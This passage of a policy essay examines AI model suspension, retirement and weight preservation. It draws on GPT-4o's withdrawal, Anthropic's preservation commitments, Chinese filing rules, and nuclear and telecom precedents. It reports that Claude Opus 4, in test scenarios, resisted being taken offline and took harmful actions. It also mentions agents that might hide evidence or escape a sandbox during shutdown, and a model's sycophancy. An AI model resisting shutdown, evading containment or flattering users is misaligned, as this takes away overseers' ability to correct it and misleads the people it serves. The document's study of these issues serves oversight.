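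Many users objected. Some relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role play or emotional support, and found GPT-5 worse at these. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would restore GPT-4o for subscribers to its Plus plan. By 12 August every paying user had it back, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI removed it again.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth and style. It said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and given users more control over their tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

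Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people. The percentage may also understate demand. Only paying customers could choose the model, so if OpenAI counted all its users, the share among paying customers was higher.

GPT-4o lasted longer in other products.

| Where customers used GPT-4o | Notice given | End of access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer accounts | None | From 7 August 2025; restored for paying users within days |
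| ChatGPT, paying users | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 |
| API, the version that tracked ChatGPT | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom GPTs (tailored chatbots) in business and education plans | By February 2026 | 3 April 2026 |
| API, May 2024 version | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| API, August and November 2024 versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 (planned) |

ChatGPT's voice and image features also continued. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says these features use a similar base model to GPT-4o but are different from the retired text model. An authority that wanted GPT-4o fully retired would have had to decide whether they were different enough to stay in service.

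OpenAI's notice was inconsistent. Fifteen days is hardly "plenty", and the last API versions seem to have received three months, though the company's policy sets a minimum of six, unless OpenAI puts them in a category with a shorter minimum. OpenAI gave no safety or compliance reason when it announced the dates. It did better with two later retirements from ChatGPT, giving 30 days' notice to users of GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice to users of o3 in May 2026.

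There was also a safety case for retiring GPT-4o, although OpenAI's January announcement cited usage and improvements to newer models. Critics had called one version almost sycophantic. According to Willison, OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. But Casey Fiesler, a professor he cites, pointed out that someone who already relied on the model for life advice could suffer if it was withdrawn without warning. The people most at risk from the model might therefore also most need it to be withdrawn gradually. A law could set a normal notice period and let developers shorten it for safety if they told the authority what the danger was.

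### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

Anthropic made its main promises about retired models in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025). It promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of any model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will interview it about its development and use, and store the transcripts with a report on the model's deployment. It will also record any preferences the model states about future models, but it did not promise to act on them.

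Anthropic's reasons for worrying about retirement include the loss to users who value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and to researchers who can no longer study old models alongside new ones. Anthropic also thinks models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which it calls the most speculative reason.

The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred to use ethical means, but it took harmful actions that Anthropic had not intended when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes models will behave better if retirement no longer means deletion.

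This seems plausible, though Anthropic's announcement included no test of it. One could run the same scenarios twice, telling the model only the second time that the company will keep its weights, and compare the results. Preservation might do little to ease the worry about a successor with different values, since that successor would still take over the work.

Anthropic had tried the interview process on Claude Sonnet 3.6 before the announcement. The model's answers were mostly neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview procedure and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

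Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. In its interview, it expressed interest in sharing its thoughts outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, the model agreed, and the company said it would publish the model's weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review the essays but do not edit them. Anthropic concedes that the interviews are an imperfect guide to a model's preferences, because the context can bias the answers. Its suggestion of a blog, for example, could have biased the model's answer.

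Anthropic kept Opus 3 available partly because users and researchers found its character unusual, and it did not promise the same for other models. It retired seven more models between February and the end of November 2026, and its deprecation page mentions no continued access for any of them. The company says the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number. Storing a model's weights costs far less than serving it.

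Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called Anthropic's promises "excellent first steps" that went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, but he wanted practical ways to keep using old models. The promises have the same weakness as the company's earlier promises to pause, in that Anthropic made them alone and could change them without anyone's agreement.

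### Ending a service in China

China requires providers to tell the government when some AI services end. The rules, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), have been in force since March 2022. Although named for recommendation algorithms, they also cover algorithms that generate content. Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, notes that China's later measures on generative AI rely on the same filing system as these rules.

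The filing duty applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider must file details such as the type of algorithm and its own assessment of it within ten working days of launch, and update them within ten working days of any change. Under Article 24, a provider that ends the service must cancel the filing within 20 working days and make "appropriate arrangements", which the rules do not define.

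If the provider does nothing, the authorities cancel the filing themselves. The official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), uses one verb (*zhuxiao*) for removing an entry after a service has ended and another (*chexiao*) for striking out an entry that the provider obtained by deceit. English translations tend to use "cancel" for both, which hides the difference between closing a record and punishing a provider. A provider that breaks the filing rules can receive a warning and, if it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious, a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000).

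Under this system, a provider doesn't need permission to shut down a service, and may notify the government almost a month after users have lost access. Notice that late is enough to keep a public register accurate, but the provider could have deleted its logs by then. The filing describes a service rather than a model, so a company that replaced one model with another in the same chatbot would probably have to update its entry, not cancel it.

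China has had separate rules for human-like AI services since 15 July 2026. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they apply to services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives AI companions and virtual relationships as examples.

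The draft that the Chinese authorities published for comment in December 2025 would have required providers to handle the closure of a companion service properly, for instance by warning users in advance or making a public statement. Providers now have to follow the final text, which may differ. A duty to warn users makes particular sense for these services because some people would experience a sudden closure as the loss of a relationship. GPT-4o's removal suggests that people can feel the same loss over a general chatbot, which a rule limited to companion services might not cover.

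### Telephone companies need permission to leave

American telephone companies face a stricter rule under section 214 of the Communications Act. A carrier may not discontinue, reduce or impair service to a community until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) certifies that doing so will not harm the public convenience and necessity. The FCC considers how much people need the service, whether they have adequate alternatives at a reasonable price, and what it costs the carrier to continue.

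In practice, carriers do not usually wait long. Under long-standing FCC rules, they must notify customers, and most applications then succeed automatically unless the agency intervenes, after 31 days for carriers without market power and 60 days for dominant ones. In July 2025 the FCC proposed loosening its rules further.

Section 214 prevents a company from cutting off a place that has no other provider. Without it, someone in a remote town with one telephone line could be left unable to call an ambulance. A frontier model rarely has such a local monopoly, because customers can reach its rivals over the same internet connection, and the developer normally offers a successor. The closest parallel would be a hospital or power company whose systems had passed safety checks with one model and could not switch quickly.

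Requiring permission for every retirement would also create a danger that doesn't arise with telephone service. A developer that finds its model helps people make a biological weapon should not have to keep offering it while officials consider the inconvenience to customers. Requiring notice is usually better than requiring permission. For the few customers that run essential services, the authority could require a longer transition on a restricted version, if the model is safe enough for that use.

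### Nuclear plants must save for their own closure

Long before an American nuclear plant closes, its owner has to show that it can pay for dismantling the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a formula to set the minimum amount. For a large pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, the formula starts from $105 million in 1986 dollars and adjusts for rising costs. Many owners pay into a trust fund outside their control, and NRC rules limit what they can take out before they have filed detailed plans.

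When a reactor closes permanently, its owner certifies to the NRC that the reactor has stopped operating and that the fuel has been removed. Once the NRC has recorded both certificates, the owner may no longer run the reactor, but the licence continues. The owner must still guard the radioactive material and normally has 60 years to finish decommissioning. The NRC ends the licence only when satisfied that the site is clean enough.

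The fund protects the public from an owner that earns money from the plant for 40 years and then goes bankrupt, leaving others to pay for a contaminated site. A retired AI model leaves nothing comparable to clean up. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. But a bankrupt developer could leave nobody to guard that drive, and its creditors might want to sell the weights to the highest bidder.

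Before granting a licence, the authority could require the developer to set aside a small fund, enough to secure the weights for several years and then delete them or pass them to an approved custodian. The amount should be based on the cost of guarding the archive, since the data costs little to store. The nuclear rules also suggest that a developer should not escape its duties by surrendering its licence. It could lose the right to deploy the model at once but still have to protect the weights.

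### How Palisades regained its authority to operate

The Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan shows that even a shutdown meant to be permanent can be reversed. Its owner, Entergy, shut the reactor down on 20 May 2022 and certified in June that it had closed for good and that the fuel had been removed from the reactor. Entergy then transferred the plant to Holtec, which planned to dismantle it. In September 2023, Holtec instead asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for an exemption that would let it withdraw the certifications.

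No NRC rule described how a closed plant could return to operation, so the agency combined its existing procedures for exemptions, licence changes and licence transfers. It reviewed whether the plant could again meet the requirements for an operating reactor, including those for safety analysis, technical limits, emergency planning and staffing. It also assessed the environmental effects and whether the new operating company was qualified. The NRC gave its main approvals in July 2025, and Palisades returned to operating status on 25 August, more than three years after the shutdown. Holtec still had to finish repairs and inspections before it could restart the reactor.

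The return was possible because Holtec still had most of the plant and the records that supported its licence. The NRC already knew the design from the reactor's earlier safety documents, so it could concentrate on what had changed. If Holtec had cut up the reactor vessel, no exemption would have helped. Holtec still had to repair many of the steam generator tubes it had kept, after inspections in 2024 found cracks in them.

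To bring back the same model, a developer needs its weights, the software that runs them, the instructions and filters used in service, and the original test results. If any of these are missing, the restored model might behave differently, and a reviewer could not tell whether the old safety findings still applied. Old software may also fail on new chips. An archive should therefore include a working copy of the whole system and a set of prompts with their original answers, so that engineers can check the restored model against them.

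A licensing law should say in advance how a developer can regain permission it has given up. The NRC had to work this out while Holtec waited. Requiring new approval for a retired model seems right, but the developer should be able to reuse old evidence that is still valid.

### Keeping or deleting the weights

One reason to keep a retired model's weights is that they may be needed for purposes nobody knew about when it was retired. Victims may discover years later that criminals used the model, and investigators would want to run it to see what it could do. They might learn from logs what the model had answered, but they would need the model itself to test how it responds to a slightly different request. Researchers who develop a new test for deception may want to run it on older models to find out when the behaviour first appeared. The developer may also have made a mistake in retiring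 the model, as OpenAI did in August 2025 when it misjudged how much its users would miss GPT-4o.

If Anthropic is right that a model might have morally relevant interests, deleting it could also harm it irreversibly. This is a weak reason on its own because so little is known about the subject, but keeping the file is an inexpensive precaution. It doesn't follow that the developer has to keep running the model.

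The main reason to delete a retired model's weights is that someone could steal them. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the outside filters that protected the hosted version, and can train away many of its refusals. A retired model can still do harm, because its knowledge of dangerous pathogens, for example, would remain useful. A company may also guard an old archive less carefully than its current product.

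A retired model is easier to protect than an active one. Nobody needs constant access to it, so the developer can keep it encrypted on machines with no network connection. Several people could each hold part of the key, so that no single employee could open the archive. If the developer later decided to delete the model, destroying every copy of the key would make all the encrypted copies useless, but the developer would still have to find and delete any unencrypted ones. Deletion also has less benefit if anyone can already download equally capable models.

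Sealed storage seems better than deletion for most models. The authority could require it for about five years after the last deployment, or longer if an investigation or court case is still open. The developer could then choose between keeping the weights under the same security and deleting them under supervision. As with ordered deletion, insecure storage could justify acting sooner, but the authority should first consider whether a more secure custodian could take the weights.

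Anthropic's promise would last longer than five years, but it would end if the company ceased to exist, when the weights may be most exposed. A developer's retirement plan should therefore name who would take over the archive if the developer went bankrupt. A buyer of the developer's other assets should not gain the right to run its retired models, and should get the weights only if it could meet the authority's security standard.

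## What each option costs and who pays

Storing a retired model costs little, but stopping a model that people are using costs much more, and customers bear part of the loss without having a say in the decision.

### Who bears the loss

| | Developer | Customers | Rivals | Authority | People exposed to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Loses sales but chooses when to return | May get little warning | Gain some customers | Has little to do unless the law requires it to approve the return | Gain protection early, if the developer acts early |
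| Suspension | Loses sales and control over the return | Lose the model suddenly, for an unknown time | Gain customers, unless they have the same fault | Must gather evidence, hear the developer and review repairs | Gain protection quickly, though defenders may lose a useful tool |
| Revocation | Loses all future income from the model | Must move permanently | Can keep the customers they gain | Must hold a full hearing and probably defend a lawsuit | Gain lasting protection, except from copies already downloaded |
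| Retirement | Gives up some income and frees computing capacity | Have time to move, if the developer gives proper notice | Can compete for customers who have to move anyway | Reads the notice and checks how the developer stores the weights | Still face the risk of theft |

Few of these costs have a documented price. Nobody has published what the June suspension cost Anthropic. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, says the company warned of "significant reputational harm" from similar future actions. The prospectus also mentions possible "material revenue losses", but that phrase concerns the federal ban and the Pentagon's supply chain label earlier in the year.

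After Fable 5 returned, its share of American companies' spending on Anthropic's tools levelled off at 11%, according to findings by the business payments company Ramp reported in the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* puts Anthropic's revenue for April to June at $11.56 billion, or about $127 million a day. As a rough estimate, 11% of 18 days' revenue is about $250 million.

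The immediate loss was probably smaller, because customers could switch to Opus 4.8 and keep paying Anthropic, and subscribers were not yet paying separately for Fable 5. But the estimate leaves out customers who left permanently. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and that many of its largest clients had no long-term contract. Losing one of the two could have cost more than the whole suspension. There is no public evidence that either left, and Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the following quarter.

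Four days after the order, Fortune (2026) asked whether investors had allowed for a government willing to switch off Anthropic's main product overnight. Other factors outweighed any concern they had about this. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, and some valued it at about $1.5 trillion by November, according to The Standard.

The authority would also have staff costs. The FAA's review of the 737 MAX took more than 60,000 staff hours, although Boeing ran most of the tests. An AI authority might need fewer hours per model, but it would have to pay enough to hire people whom frontier developers also want.

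### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An authority receives a report that a model may help criminals rob banks, and thinks there is a 20% chance the report is right. If it is, criminals will steal $1 billion a month while the model stays in service. Banks will later recover 60% of the money, leaving a loss of $400 million a month. The model is worth $100 million a month to its developer and customers combined and has 12 months of useful life left. A review takes one month, costs almost nothing and always gets the right answer. If it confirms the flaw, the authority ends the model's permission.

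The table gives the expected cost of each choice, meaning the average cost if the authority faced the same situation many times.

| Choice | Banks recover 60% | Banks recover nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model in service without a review | $960 million | $2,400 million |
| Review the model while it stays in service | $300 million | $420 million |
| Suspend the model during the review | $320 million | $320 million |
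| Revoke permission at once | $1,200 million | $1,200 million |

If banks recover 60%, the authority should review the model but leave it running. Suspension would cost $100 million in lost service and prevent an expected loss of only $80 million (20% of $400 million). Either way, there is a 20% chance that the review confirms the flaw and the model's last 11 months are lost. Those months are worth $1,100 million, which adds $220 million to the expected cost of both choices.

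If the stolen money cannot be recovered, the expected loss during the review rises to $200 million, twice the cost of suspension. The authority should then suspend the model, even though the evidence against it is no stronger than before. With unrecoverable losses of $1 billion a month, suspension is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real flaw is above 10%.

Immediate revocation costs $880 million more than suspension in both columns, because there is an 80% chance that the model is harmless and has 11 useful months left. The authority can still revoke after a review, so revoking first only means deciding without the review's findings.

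Real reviews make mistakes, so suppose this one misses a real flaw one time in ten and nobody notices for the remaining 11 months. With unrecoverable losses, suspension then costs $518 million on average, still far less than revocation. Immediate revocation is cheaper only if the flaw would do more than about $4.1 billion of harm a month. A model that could help start a pandemic might do that much harm, but one that helps with ordinary fraud probably would not.

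The 20% would be the least reliable number in a real case. In June, officials had a report of one bypass and little basis for any percentage. They could still have worked out how likely a serious flaw had to be to justify a suspension, and asked whether their evidence plausibly supported a probability that high.

### Why a developer might hide a fault

The example counts a dollar the developer loses the same as a dollar stolen from a bank. A developer may not.

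Suppose $60 million of the model's monthly value is the developer's profit. Its engineers find the flaw first, and managers think there is a 30% chance that the authority will learn of it some other way. Reporting the flaw leads to a month's suspension and costs the developer $60 million. Hiding it has an expected cost of $18 million, plus 30% of any penalty for concealment. Leaving aside conscience and lawsuits, the penalty would have to exceed $140 million for reporting to cost less than hiding. If reporting halved the suspension, a penalty of just over $40 million would be enough.

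An American pilot who admits a mistake could likewise give the FAA grounds to suspend his licence. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before it shares the information. The FAA may still record a violation if it learns of one from another source. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend his licence if the violation was inadvertent, he reported it within ten days, and he has had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

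NASA has received well over a million reports and has used them to warn the industry of hazards. This is good evidence that people will report mistakes when reporting protects them, although we can't tell from it how many accidents the scheme has prevented.

Airlines have a separate scheme that is closer to what an AI developer would need. An airline that discovers its own inadvertent violation can avoid a fine if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out, stops the violation immediately and makes a lasting repair that the agency accepts.

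In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had flown 46 aircraft without mandatory inspections for cracks in the fuselage. It should have grounded them until it had inspected them, but it kept flying them for days, and an FAA supervisor knew. Some had cracks. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2009 Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million.

An AI authority could waive fines for a developer that reports a fault promptly, but it should never promise to leave a dangerous model in service. Developers would therefore still have some incentive to hide faults. Inspecting a few dozen aircraft briefly interrupts part of an airline's business, whereas suspending a model may stop most of a developer's sales.

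Reports from outsiders discourage hiding because they make discovery more likely. According to *Investor and Informant*, in the newsletter aicentral (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally told the Treasury Secretary the evening before the order that his researchers had bypassed Fable 5. Amazon had invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic, but it also sold competing models that the order didn't affect. An authority would need to test such a report itself, since a company with something to gain might exaggerate.

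### Why a developer might resist a pause

A developer that rents computing capacity only when it needs it can cut its costs during a pause, but Anthropic has promised to pay for much of its capacity whether it uses it or not. According to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a September Reuters report on the company's draft prospectus published by CNA, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and about 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. If it spends less with Google than it promised, it has to pay Google the difference. Its agreements with Elon Musk's xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, largely allow cancellation at 90 days' notice.

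The Standard reports that Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November gave a total of $895.4 billion, including about $69.8 billion due within 12 months. At its July to September rate, Anthropic would earn slightly less in a year than the amount due in that time. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) adds that the total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under agreements with no fixed price.

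Fixed commitments can more than double the cost of a pause. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If the company could stop all of that spending during a pause, every $100 of lost sales would save it $55 and leave it $45 worse off. If it could stop none of it, it would be $100 worse off, unless it used the idle machines for another model or for training.

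An opinion article on Common Dreams argues that these commitments, together with pressure from public shareholders, will give Anthropic a powerful incentive to resist any pause. It proposes licences that let an authority pause training or deployment even if the developer has a contract to pay for unused capacity. Such a contract makes the developer pay for a pause but doesn't forbid one. If the law also cancelled the payments, the loss would move to the companies that built the data centres, and they would probably charge more in future to cover the risk.

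Anthropic could also survive a pause of a few weeks, though the pause might disappoint investors. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, nearly twice the commitments due in the next year.

The company has paused training since making many of these promises. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that it delayed training a new base model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft. In the IPO filing, the company also warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. The pause is some evidence against the strongest version of the incentive argument, but withdrawing a product that already earns money would be a harder test, since customers could keep paying for existing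 models during the pause.

### Making a stop less costly

An authority could credit voluntary pauses by counting the days towards any later suspension or by reducing a penalty. A developer that stopped its model on Monday would then be no worse off than one that waited for an order on Friday. But a developer might seek credit for pausing a model it was about to retire anyway, so the authority should give credit only if the developer reports the danger when it pauses and keeps the model offline until it has fixed the fault.

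A fallback model reduces the harm to customers. *Grounded*, by aicentral, reports that less than five hours after the government's letter arrived in June, software that called Fable 5 was getting an error message that pointed to Opus 4.8. A person reading the message could switch, but an unattended program would fail unless it switched automatically. The larger problem is that a fallback from the same developer may share the fault. Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. If so, moving users there did nothing about the danger that worried officials.

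Some customers need time to test even a good substitute. A law could let hospitals, power companies and emergency services keep using a suspended model for perhaps 72 hours while they switch. The authority could use a list of customers approved in advance, as in O'Brien and colleagues' example, because nobody will have time to check applications when an order is issued. But every exemption also gives access to attackers who steal an exempt customer's password. If the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, a power company may be the worst place to leave it running. The authority should be able to refuse a grace period in such cases.

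Agents need a different kind of grace period. An AI agent might be halfway through moving a company's payroll records when its model is shut off, leaving some records in the old system and some in the new one. An orderly shutdown would block new tasks, let each agent reach a safe stopping point within a few minutes, cancel its passwords and give its owner a list of unfinished work. But an agent that was already misbehaving could use those minutes to finish an attack or hide the evidence. Software outside the model should therefore control the shutdown and cut off a suspect agent at once, even if that leaves work unfinished. Some of the technology for this exists. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA platform that can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent if it tries to leave its sandbox. The paper also argues that no responsible company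 director could approve an agent whose authority nobody can revoke.

### Insurance, bonds and compensation

Insurance could pay people harmed by a model, or customers who lose money when it goes offline. The Common Dreams article proposes that licences require insurance and compensation funds in proportion to the harm a model might plausibly do. Blycha and colleagues write that strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was not careless, would discourage the use of agents unless companies had a way to manage and insure the risk.

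Insurers would struggle to set premiums, because they have only one suspension of a major hosted model to study and no record of AI catastrophes. Money also can't repair catastrophic harm, as the Common Dreams article itself says. Insurance therefore works better for bank fraud and lost business than for a pandemic.

A bond is simpler. The developer deposits money before it gets a licence, and the authority can use it to pay customers or victims if the developer fails to. The bond would have to be much larger than the fund for guarding retired weights because it would cover other people's losses. A $1 billion bond would hardly affect a company with Anthropic's cash but could keep a new rival out of the market. Scaling the bond to the model's sales would help small developers, but a small developer's model can do as much damage as a large one's.

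Finally, the government could pay when it suspends a model by mistake. The Federal Tort Claims Act makes this difficult in the United States because it generally bars claims over officials' policy judgements. In Britain, by contrast, food businesses can receive compensation. Section 12 of the Food Safety Act 1990 allows an official who finds an imminent risk to health to close a food business immediately. The authority must compensate the owner for losses caused by the closure unless it applies to a court within three days and the court agrees that the risk existed when the official acted.

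A similar rule for AI would discourage careless orders and might make developers more willing to report faults. But it could also make officials too cautious. A restaurant loses perhaps a few thousand pounds in a week, whereas the rough estimate for Fable 5 is about $250 million in 18 days. An official who feared such a bill might wait for proof while a dangerous model stayed online. This objection seems serious enough to justify narrowing the rule. The government could pay only if officials lacked reasonable evidence when they acted, and only up to a fixed limit. The money could come from a central fund rather than the authority's own budget. Customers should probably be able to claim too, since they had no control over the fault.

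### Whether users move to less regulated models

Critics of suspension can argue that it achieves little if users move to a rival model. The rival may have weaker safeguards, and if its developer has published the weights, no authority can switch it off. The events of June 2026 are a first test of this argument.

*Investor and Informant* reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu announced an open-weights model, GLM-5.2, within 24 hours of the order and presented the ban as proof that foreign customers could not rely on American models. Zhipu's shares closed 33% higher the following Monday. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) describes the same doubts about American reliability. But the share price reflects what investors expected, and Zhipu must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready before the order, because a company can't build a large model in a day.

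Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use many companies' models through one account, is better evidence. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6% in the last full week of June, while the share of Zhipu's GLM models rose from almost nothing to 6.7%. But total traffic grew from about 29 trillion to 32 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), so Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 0.4 trillion while GLM's grew by about 2.1 trillion. Even if Anthropic would otherwise have kept its launch-week share, it lost about 1 trillion tokens. That is less than half of GLM's gain, so most of GLM's growth must have come from somewhere else.

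Price probably explains much of it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a million output tokens cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The move to cheaper models also began before the suspension. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) traces rapid growth in Chinese models on OpenRouter back to March. OpenRouter's customers may also be unusually willing to switch, because the service is designed for switching between models.

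Ordinary American businesses moved more slowly. Among companies that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open-weights models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, according to Ramp's figures in Fortune (2026). The figures don't show how much of that rise came from the suspension and how much from six months of lower prices. Ramp's chief economist, quoted by 24tv.ua, said earlier trends had pointed to Anthropic capturing the market, but OpenAI's newest model was very good and Fable had fallen short of expectations. Customers who went to OpenAI were still using a hosted American model that the government could ask to have restricted.

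The June evidence supports only a weak version of the displacement argument. Some users probably moved to open models because of the suspension, but no published figures show a mass departure. A suspension of several months, or a second one soon after the first, might have a larger effect. HSF Kramer, in advice to clients, already questioned whether businesses outside the United States should rely on American models that might suddenly disappear.

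Displacement also matters less for safety if the alternative model lacks the dangerous ability. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the best systems. If open models stay that far behind, a short suspension can keep a new ability away from most criminals while software makers repair the flaws it could exploit. After six months, anyone might be able to download a model with a similar ability, and the suspension would then mainly hurt the developer and its customers. Before renewing a long suspension, an authority should test whether the best open models have the same ability.
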